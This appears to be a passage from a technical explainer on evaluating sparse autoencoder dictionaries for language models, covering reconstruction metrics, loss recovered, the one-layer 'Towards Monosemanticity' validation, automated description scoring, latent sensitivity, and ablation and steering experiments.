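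The name does not always refer to the same formula. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the one above, while *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activations. A constant offset does not affect variance, so if every reconstruction were wrong by the same vector, the second formula would still give 1. Training normally removes such an offset by adjusting the decoder's constant b_d, but one could appear when someone applies the dictionary to a different model or kind of text.

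Some papers, such as *Mind the Tail* (2026), also report the cosine similarity between x and x̂. The measure compares only their directions, so it cannot detect shrinkage. If every x̂ were half of x, the cosine similarity would be 1, while the explained variance would be 0.75 for activations that average zero.

### L0 and latent density

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, and the density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active:

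L0 = (1/N) Σ over tokens of (number of latents with fᵢ(x) > 0)

densityᵢ = (number of tokens with fᵢ(x) > 0) / N

A latent's density is the fraction of tokens in the test text on which it fires. The densities of all latents add up to L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. A dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50 therefore has an average density of about 0.3%. But L0 would also be 50 if the same 50 latents fired on every token and the rest never fired, and those latents would carry almost no information about individual tokens. Researchers therefore also plot the distribution of densities.

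Lieberum and colleagues measured how often each Gemma Scope latent fired across 20,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Most latents fired less often in wider dictionaries, but there was still a cluster that fired extremely often. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty on such latents and could eliminate all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that frequently active latents were slightly harder to interpret.

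The number of dead latents depends on how much text researchers check. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts latents that never fire on its test set, and *Mind the Tail* includes latents that fire less often than a small threshold. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead under Gao and colleagues' rule, but researchers could see it fire in a larger sample.

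### Loss recovered

Explained variance treats every part of the activation alike, although the model may depend on a small part and ignore a large one. To test the effect on predictions, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure its cross-entropy loss. They compare this with the loss of the intact model and with the loss after an ablation that removes the layer's information:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

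Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.00. Setting the layer's activations to zero raises the loss to 4.00, while replacing them with the dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 3.21. The dictionary then recovers (4.00 − 3.21) / (4.00 − 3.00) = 79% of the loss increase caused by zeroing the layer.

Now suppose the researchers ablate the layer by setting its activations to their average, which gives a loss of 3.50. The same dictionary recovers (3.50 − 3.21) / (3.50 − 3.00) = 58%. Its reconstructions have not changed, but in this example the average is a better substitute than zero, so there is less loss to recover. A paper that reports loss recovered must therefore state the baseline. The preprint of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the measure with zero ablation. Bricken and colleagues also use this baseline for the 79% and 94.5% they report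 for two dictionaries on their one-layer transformer.

The site also affects the percentage. Zeroing one MLP layer removes only that layer's contribution, whereas zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers have passed on. If this raised the loss to 10.00 in the example, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.21 would score 97%. Reporting the increase in loss itself, here 0.21, avoids this problem. Lieberum and colleagues call this increase delta loss, and found it consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for those on MLP or attention outputs, although the FVU was about the same. They suspect that even small errors in the residual stream matter because all later layers read from it.

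The average loss can barely change when the reconstruction improves some predictions and worsens others, so Gao and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the dictionary. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and is zero only if the predictions are identical.

### The remaining loss of the GPT-4 dictionary

OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline that zeroes the residual stream. Gao and colleagues considered this figure misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. They proposed measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the dictionary inserted. For GPT-4, this was 10% of the compute used to train it.

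The two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows. Training with a tenth of the compute raises the loss much less than zeroing the residual stream does, but it still produces a considerably weaker model. The compute figure is easier to relate to capability, but calculating it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for that family of models, which outsiders often don't know. It also describes only the average loss, so GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted may fail on different inputs from a model trained with less compute.

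That result dates from June 2024. For the later Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues plot delta loss and FVU against L0 but do not convert the loss into compute. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 gave better reconstruction. The models, sites and test texts differ, so these results do not show whether the newer dictionaries preserve more of their models' performance than OpenAI's did.

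### Comparing two dictionaries

A dictionary that uses more latents per token will usually reconstruct better, even if its directions are no better. To compare two training methods, researchers therefore use each method to train several dictionaries of the same width, varying λ or k, and plot the reconstruction error or the loss against L0. One method is better at a given L0 if its curve is lower there.

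The whole curve matters because the ranking of SAE types can change along it. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK SAEs preserved the loss best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Between 100 and 500, most types performed about equally. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several dictionaries with L0 values between 20 and 200. The ranking may also depend on the model and the training setup. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs matched or outperformed TopK and Gated SAEs at the same sparsity.

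Widths should also match, because each active latent carries more information in a wider dictionary. Identifying one latent among 131,072 takes 17 bits, while identifying one among 16.8 million takes 24. With 32 active latents, that is up to 544 bits in the narrower dictionary and 768 in the wider one, not counting how strongly each latent fires. Gao and colleagues therefore call it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across widths. Dead latents complicate the comparison, because two dictionaries of the same width can differ greatly in how many latents they use.

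A comparison at unequal widths can still be informative if the method with the larger dictionary performs worse. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' comparison, standard SAEs performed worse than Gated SAEs despite having larger dictionaries.

Dictionaries also have to be compared on the same test text. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error is close to zero at the start of a passage and rises quickly over the first few tokens, so dictionaries may score better on short passages than on long ones. Of the kinds of text they tested, Gemma Scope's dictionaries preserved the loss best on mathematics exercises and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, possibly because they were trained mostly on English text.

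### What the dictionary leaves out

The error x − x̂ is the part of the activation that no active latent accounts for. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of this error is predictable, so it is not just random noise that one could reasonably ignore. They took published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and used about 150,000 activations to fit linear formulas that predict the error from x. On 97,000 other activations, the formulas explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and, depending on the SAE, 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself.

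Missing latents could partly explain why the error is predictable. If the network represents a feature that the dictionary lacks, the feature's direction stays in the error whenever the feature is present, and a linear function of x may be able to predict that part of the error. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, because the error would then point the same way as x. But Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the predicted error and x, so shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation.

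Engels and colleagues call the part that the formula cannot predict the nonlinear error. For example, if a dictionary explains 75% of the variance and a linear formula predicts half of what remains, the nonlinear error is about 12.5% of the total. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries became wider at the same L0. If the trend continues, wider dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear error. When they kept the directions and replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search, the unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

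Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error contains few features that a larger dictionary could learn. To test this, they trained one new SAE on the linear part of a single dictionary's error and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences support their view, but they are small and come from one dictionary.

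When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. A dictionary therefore incompletely describes what the model uses, so anyone tracing a computation through latents should keep the error as a separate term and report how much of the effect passes through it.

A dictionary can have a very high loss recovered and still miss features. Suppose a feature matters on one token in a million, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.000005, far too little to notice. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of such features, and expect each further gain in loss recovered to require more of them. Failing to find a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

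### Why good scores do not validate latents

Training already minimises the reconstruction error and limits L0, so good values mainly confirm that the training worked. A worse set of latents can even score better. Suppose the network represents a pig as the sum of two directions, one for "mammal" and one for "pig". A dictionary with a latent for each needs two active latents. If the "pig" latent instead learns the sum of both directions, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, and the "mammal" latent does not activate on pigs. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is lower, but the "mammal" latent now has an exception that is missing from its label. This is the absorption error that Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at typical sparsity, but scored best on absorption and several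 other tests of individual concepts.

Loss recovered is somewhat more independent, since a standard SAE is not trained on the language model's loss. But it tests all the latents together, so a good score does not show that any one of them has a clear meaning. For example, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that SAEs trained end to end, meaning on the language model's predictions, matched other SAEs on cross-entropy but did notably worse on several *SAEBench* tests, including absorption. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs whose random directions were only slightly adjusted nearly matched fully trained ones on loss. It also reports that on artificial data, a dictionary can reconstruct well while finding few of the true features.

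Bricken and colleagues had hoped to find a single, better metric. They reasoned that the best decomposition might be the one that minimises the total information in the autoencoder and the data. Describing activations with fewer latents would lower this total, but leaving more of the activations unexplained would raise it. In practice, the total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. Some runs with hundreds of active latents per token and low reconstruction error had a lower total than much sparser runs. They instead inspected latents by hand, checked densities and reconstruction error, and tested on toy models whose true features they knew.

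McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still had no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Karvonen and colleagues use eight measures and argue against combining them into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary. They consider the curve of reconstruction against sparsity necessary but not sufficient for evaluating a dictionary. Researchers can use the curve to reject a poorly trained dictionary or choose between settings, but they have to test each latent directly to find out what it represents.

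## The first full validation, on a one-layer model

The October 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues is a useful example of validation. They examined a few latents in detail, compared a wider sample with neurons, and repeated the procedure on a network with scrambled weights.

### The network and the five claims

Bricken and colleagues chose about the simplest language model they could not already explain. It has one attention block followed by one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, far more than a model that small needs, hoping that long training would produce cleaner representations. A small network should have fewer features for a dictionary to cover. Because no layer follows the MLP, a latent affects the next-token predictions almost directly, so its effect is easy to calculate.

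Of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary, 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups from further analysis, so their general results describe the remaining 89%.

"Towards Monosemanticity" examines four latents in detail, which fire on Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. It tries to establish five claims about each: the latent fires almost only in the expected context (specificity), fires on most instances of that context (sensitivity), changes the output in a way that fits its label, does not correspond to any single neuron, and resembles a latent found when the whole procedure is run on a second network.

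### When the Arabic-script latent fires

To test specificity and sensitivity on millions of tokens, the researchers needed a way to recognise Arabic script without using the latent. They gave each piece of text s a score:

log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)]

P(s) is the probability of s in the whole training text, and P(s | Arabic) is its probability within Arabic-script text. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic), which is easy to estimate because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. If s consists only of Arabic characters, P(Arabic | s) is 1. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the text, so the score is then ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. If s contains any other character, the researchers set P(Arabic | s) to one in ten billion, and the score drops to about −16.

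Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is 98% when the latent's activity is above 5, but only 25% when it is barely active. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so weak activity is still evidence of Arabic script, although three out of four weak firings are on other tokens.

Strong activity influences this network's predictions more than weak activity does, and most of the latent's total activity comes from Arabic text. The weak activity is harder to explain. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the right one, which could make the latent respond weakly to unrelated text.

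To measure sensitivity, they correlated the latent's activity with the script score over 40 million tokens and got 0.74, a figure that both false alarms and misses lower. In a random sample of text, the latent missed five instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic latent fired on exactly those tokens. The network's tokeniser also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the second, while a different latent fires on the first. A monitor that used only the main latent would miss some Arabic text that other latents in the dictionary detect.

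Errors in the score can also lower the correlation. The DNA latent had a correlation of 0.8 with a score that recognises only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G. In the examples the researchers inspected, nearly all the disagreements were DNA that the score had missed, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. The base64 latent's correlation was only 0.38, which they attribute mostly to the score also accepting hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate latent. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the disagreements. A stricter test would correct the score first and then apply it to new text.

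### What the latent does to the output

A latent that fires reliably on Arabic script might still reflect only a pattern in the text, rather than something the model uses. The latent's effects on the model's output can settle which is true, because they were not used to train the dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues first calculated the effect from the weights. They multiplied the latent's direction by the MLP layer's output weights, and then by the weights that convert the residual stream into a score for every next token. Most tokens had values near zero. A small, separate group, made up of Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them, had strongly positive values.

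This calculation could overstate the effect. The latent's contribution might be too small to matter, or other parts of the network might already have made Arabic tokens extremely unlikely wherever the latent fires. The calculation also only approximates the network's final normalisation step. The researchers therefore ablated the latent on real passages by subtracting its contribution from the activation:

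x′ = x − f(x)d

Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so any change in the predictions comes from this one latent. Ablation made Arabic-script tokens less likely, both where the latent had been highly active and where it had been about half as active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. Finally, the researchers prompted the network with the numbers from 1 to 10 and steered it by setting the latent to its highest observed value. The network generated text that matched the latent's label.

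These tests are good evidence that the network uses the direction, but a direction that mixed several Arabic-related features would probably pass them too. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that a unit has a single meaning only if it corresponds to one causally relevant variable in the network's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Ablation and steering provide evidence about the first condition but little about the second.

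The base64 latents show why the second condition is difficult. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The digit latent gives much less support to another digit as the next token, which makes sense because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third seemed to fire arbitrarily until the researchers noticed that it responds to base64 that encodes readable text. Splitting the original latent revealed distinctions that the network makes. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary summarises the features that a larger one separates, and do not conclude that the single latent was wrong.

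### Neurons and a second network

The researchers checked whether dictionary learning had simply rediscovered an unusually clear neuron. They searched for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example and 18 English ones. The latent's direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone labelling the neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed the Arabic-script latent.

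Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) suggests this is typical. He trained a dictionary on a different one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and set aside the latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. About 92% of the rest had directions spread over many neurons, and 4% depended mainly on one. Of the first eight he examined, six seemed interpretable.

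To test the fifth claim, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same text from a different random start and trained a dictionary on its activations. The latent in the new dictionary that best matched the Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.91 with it. The best matches for the other three latents had correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The latents are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But both networks learned from the same text, so both dictionaries could have picked up the same regularity in the data.

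Two latents that fire together can also have different effects. The effects of the two Arabic latents had a correlation of only 0.23 across all possible next tokens. Both strongly promote Arabic tokens, but their small effects on the thousands of other tokens are largely unrelated. Bricken and colleagues attribute these small effects to interference from superposition, and suspect that the network would ideally have none of them.

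Nanda found a case in which recurrence was hard to interpret. About 60% of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. When he trained another SAE from a different random start, the direction reappeared with a cosine similarity of 0.96. He could not work out what it represented, but he took its return as a sign that it was a real property of the network. A reader proposed instead that these latents were slowly dying, and that training pushed them all towards whichever direction made them fire least. Nanda found this persuasive but remained unsure. If the reader is right, a direction can recur because the training procedure is the same each time, even if it is not a feature of the network.

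### Comparing typical latents with neurons

Bricken and colleagues chose the four latents because they were easy to define in code, so they are not a fair sample. A latent for text about fantasy games, for example, would have been much harder to test this way. One of the researchers therefore scored 412 activity intervals from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron.

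To avoid relying on top examples, the researchers divided each unit's range, from zero to its highest activity, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. The rater formed one interpretation of the unit and scored each interval against it. He gave up to 3 points for his confidence, 5 for how well the tokens fitted, 3 for how well the promoted next tokens fitted, and 3 for how specific the interpretation was. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Other researchers have since disputed how poorly neurons do in larger models.

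A few careless ratings could not explain a difference this large. But the difference depends on the judgement of one person with a stake in the result, who saw an average of only two or three intervals per unit.

Equal intervals also give strong activity more weight than it has in ordinary text. If 90% of a latent's firings fell in the lowest two intervals, those two would still make up only 2/11, or 18%, of the sampled intervals. The median of 12 therefore describes the range of activity rather than the typical firing, and the interpretations fitted the weaker intervals less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same issue about the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which also showed examples from evenly spaced intervals, and proposes printing the share of all activations next to each interval.

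To cover more units, Bricken and colleagues used automated interpretability, with Anthropic's language model Claude 2 doing what GPT-4 had done for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Claude predicted each unit's activity from a description of the unit, on about 60 new examples of nine tokens each. In a third of these examples, tokens that had strongly activated the unit appeared in other contexts. The description "the word 'the'" would fail on such examples if the latent fired on "the" only in texts about machine learning. Latents scored significantly better than neurons.

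This result depends on a sample in which the latents fire far more often than they do in ordinary text. When the researchers reweighted the examples to match natural frequencies, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and its description covers all those tokens but also wrongly covers one token in 1,000. On ordinary text, the description would make about ten false predictions of firing for each correct one. Bricken and colleagues think the reweighted score penalizes small errors too much and descriptions that almost always predict zero too little. It is still the more relevant score for anyone using a description to find rare events.

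Claude also had to use each description to distinguish the next tokens that a unit promotes from randomly chosen tokens. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Because this test concerns the model's output, a description based only on patterns in the text would not be enough to pass it.

### The shuffled-weight control

To find out how much of this came from the text, the researchers randomly shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices. This kept the individual weights but destroyed what the network had learned. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled network's activations and ran the same tests.

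The automated descriptions had a higher median score at predicting latents' activity in the shuffled network than in the trained one. Many of the shuffled network's latents fire on one particular token, such as "file" or "nature", which makes them very easy to describe. Such latents were less common in the trained network. Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher, and the shuffled network's scored about as poorly as neurons.

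Human raters scored the trained network higher, partly because the rubric included points for sensible effects on the output. A network with shuffled weights has no such effects, so its latents could not earn those points. As expected, Claude did no better than chance at predicting which tokens the shuffled network's latents promote.

A good automated score for activity is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found something the network learned. Later studies with other random controls found the same problem. Researchers who use such scores should at least separate the single-token latents and also report the latents' effects on the network's output.

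### How much of the layer the latents account for

Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss and their largest recovered 94.5%, but they consider these figures overestimates because the baseline is zero ablation. In informal experiments, they reached similar percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. Nanda's dictionary recovered 92% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but replacing the layer with its average activation already recovered 25%. Relative to that average, the dictionary recovered (92 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 89%.

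Recovering 79% of the loss also doesn't mean that people understand 79% of the layer, because the reconstruction includes latents that nobody can interpret. As a stricter measure, Bricken and colleagues propose replacing the latents' activities with those predicted from their descriptions and then measuring the loss. They estimated in 2023 that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

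Training on the MLP layer's neuron activations causes another problem, which Nanda noticed in his own model. The layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so its output weights discard at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron activations. Activity in those dimensions cannot affect the output, but the SAE is still trained to reconstruct it. The transformer of Bricken and colleagues has the same ratio, with 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Nanda recommends training on the layer's output instead.

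### The parallel study of deeper networks

A latent's effects are harder to predict in a deeper network, where later layers can transform its contribution. Cunningham and colleagues had published a study of such networks a few weeks earlier. They trained dictionaries mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They did not use human raters or a network with shuffled weights, but they compared their latents with more alternatives. These included random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

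They scored 150 units per method much as OpenAI had scored the neurons of GPT-2 XL, but with GPT-3.5 making the predictions. The latents had the highest average scores in the early layers. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, ICA did about equally well, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. Leaving out the strongly activating excerpts and scoring only on random text lowered all the scores, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in the early layers.

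The absolute scores were modest, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five latents from one layer. Cunningham and colleagues also found individual entries of the residual stream no more interpretable than random directions, so outscoring those entries is less impressive than outscoring MLP neurons.

Their main causal test used a known behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should complete it with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the latents' activities, and copied these into the run on the original sentence, adding more latents at each step. They used KL divergence to measure how close the predictions after each step were to those for the "Vanessa" version. The dictionary achieved a given change with fewer and smaller edits than PCA. A dictionary trained without a sparsity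 penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity made the difference. The test used only 50 examples of a single task, so how far the result extends to other behaviours is uncertain.

They also examined individual latents, including one that fires on apostrophes. Ablating it mainly lowers the score of a following "s", as in "let's". But the dictionaries lost a good deal of information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 25 to 40, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47.

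On MLP layers, the site that Bricken and colleagues used, many latents were easier to interpret than neurons, but outside the early layers a large number were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might fire often enough to be scored. Bricken and colleagues had far more data and used resampling, and only 4% of the latents in their main dictionary were dead.

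## Testing what learned units respond to and what they do

Bricken and colleagues tested what four latents respond to and what they do largely by hand, which is impractical for a dictionary with millions.

### Scoring descriptions

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues automated the work with an open-source pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 short passages in which the latent was active and asked for a short description. The active tokens were marked and their strengths listed. A language model then used the description to make predictions about further passages.

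The main scoring procedures differ in what the language model must predict. Suppose a latent's description is "words for family members" and the sentence is "My sister called the bank". In simulation, which OpenAI used for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the language model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, perhaps 8 on "sister" and 0 on the rest. In detection, the language model reads passages five at a time and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. It should accept the example sentence if "sister" is marked and reject it if "bank" is marked.

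Simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two. Paulo and colleagues also think yes-or-no questions suit latents better. A latent is zero on nearly all tokens, so most of the variation in its activity comes from whether it fires.

For a dictionary with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Guessing gives 0.5, and random descriptions scored 0.51. The pipeline described millions of latents, but these medians come from a test set of about 500. Descriptions that people wrote for 100 latents scored about the same as Llama's, so better writing alone would probably not raise the scores much.

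A description can do well on one test and badly on another. One latent, described as firing on verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The description identified the right kind of token, such as "is", but was too vague about which sentences make the latent fire on it. Another latent, for web links that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scoring model could recognise a marked link but could not predict which part of it would activate the latent. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

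The scores also depend on which passages the describing model sees. For one latent, the passages with the strongest activity led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things. Passages from the whole range of activity also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the broader description they produced raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest passages were about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89 on detection. The wider sample hid this pattern, and the description based on it scored 0.54. On average, sampling the whole range did slightly better.

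### How a good score can hide missed cases

Detection compares passages where the latent fires with random passages where it does not, so detection is a poor test of how much of a concept the latent covers. The table shows the activity of a hypothetical latent labelled "harmful requests" on 100,000 passages.

| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
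| No harmful request | 10 | 98,990 | 99,000 |
| Total | 210 | 99,790 | 100,000 |

Suppose a detection test draws 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 on which it does not, and the scoring model always recognises a harmful request. About 95 of the active passages contain one, so the model classifies those correctly. Only 0.8% of the inactive passages contain one, so it classifies about 99 of them correctly. The description scores 97%, yet the latent fires on only 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests, a sensitivity of 20%, and a monitor based on it would miss the rest. The test samples few of these misses because they are rare among the inactive passages. To find them, researchers have to collect harmful requests and check whether the latent fires on each.

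Templeton and colleagues mainly measured the opposite property, specificity, in their study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate how well a latent's label matched the text on which the latent fired. A 3 meant the latent cleanly picked out matching text, a 2 meant the active words were only loosely related to the label or the matching text was nearby, a 1 meant the connection was vague or distant, and a 0 meant the label was irrelevant. Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four latents.

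One of these was the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. The ratings for all four latents were high when activation was strong and fell as it weakened. Templeton and colleagues chose these latents because their meanings were straightforward, so the ratings are not typical of the dictionary.

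Researchers wrote new inputs to narrow down what a less obvious latent represents. It fired when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", so it might have represented Python errors or typos. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python, but it didn't fire on the same typo in English prose. It also fired on code that divides by zero, where nothing is misspelled. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

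Sensitivity was harder to measure, because generating text about a concept without bias is difficult and a latent may represent something narrower than its label. As a basic check, "Scaling Monosemanticity" used the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation in every language.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested the sensitivity of latents without using labels. They gave a small version of GPT-4.1 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it for 10 new passages like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 1 million and tested the 2,061 that met their conditions. Most had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored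 at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

Poor imitation explains few of the cases in which a generated passage failed to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with the latent's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

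Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, which was 0.85 to 0.87 with 1 million latents and 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. The decline appeared in all seven types of SAE tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. One known cause is absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire where a narrower one does. At a given width, dictionaries with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity.

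These figures cover only part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. In the dictionaries with 1 million latents, these two criteria excluded 79%.

The method also tests a latent only against text like its own examples. If the latent in the table fired only on harmful requests phrased as questions, the new passages would probably be questions too. The latent's sensitivity could then be close to 1, although it misses 80% of harmful requests. Researchers who want to use a latent to detect a concept therefore still need examples collected without looking at the latent.

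### Ablation and steering

Ablating a latent on text where it is active tests whether the network depends on it there. If the output does not change, the network may still use the latent, because another latent or the reconstruction error can carry the same information. If the output gets much worse, the latent may support language in general rather than the behaviour in question. Researchers therefore ablate random latents for comparison and check the effect on unrelated tasks.

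Setting a latent to zero is a fairly natural intervention, because most latents are zero on most tokens. A neuron or a whole layer may never be zero, so researchers often set it to its average instead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried both methods on neurons and larger parts of five language models and reached the same conclusions with each.

Steering sets a latent to a chosen value, often on text where it would otherwise be inactive. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they held the code-error latent at three times its maximum, Claude produced a false error message for a correct program. They also steered a latent that fires on functions that add numbers. With this latent at five times its maximum, Claude gave 3 as the result of a function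 that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

These results are good evidence for the labels. Templeton and colleagues based each label on text that activates the latent, and the labels then predicted the effects of steering on text that does not. But steering shows only that a direction can change the output, not that the model normally uses it. Later layers may respond to a large artificial push along a direction even if the model's own activity along it is too weak to matter. There is separate evidence that Claude normally uses the addition latent, which was among the ten latents with the largest estimated effect on the answer when Claude had to run code that adds numbers.

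Steering often uses values far outside a latent's normal range. The bridge latent was set to ten times its maximum observed activation. The code-error latent was also set to minus five times its maximum, which made Claude predict the output that a faulty program would have given without the bug. A ReLU encoder never outputs negative values, so this tests the effect of the latent's direction at a value the latent never takes. Very strong steering can also make a model produce nearly the same output whatever the prompt, and Paulo and colleagues point out that such an effect is trivial to describe. They therefore adjusted the strength for each latent until the model's next-token predictions had changed by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence.

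Tests of steering need to measure side effects separately from the intended effect. Conmy and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, steered GPT-2 XL and measured how often its completions contained words from a target list and how much the steering raised its loss on ordinary text. They started from an existing steering vector for anger, the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and "Calm". The most active latent on the last token of "Anger" was clearly about anger. Adding this latent's direction alone produced angry completions more often than the original vector did at the same increase in loss.

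That test also shows how such measurements can go wrong. The strength that produced the most anger-related words was just over 30 times the latent's activity on the word "Anger". The word list was incomplete, so a completion that began by calling the reader a fool counted as a failure.

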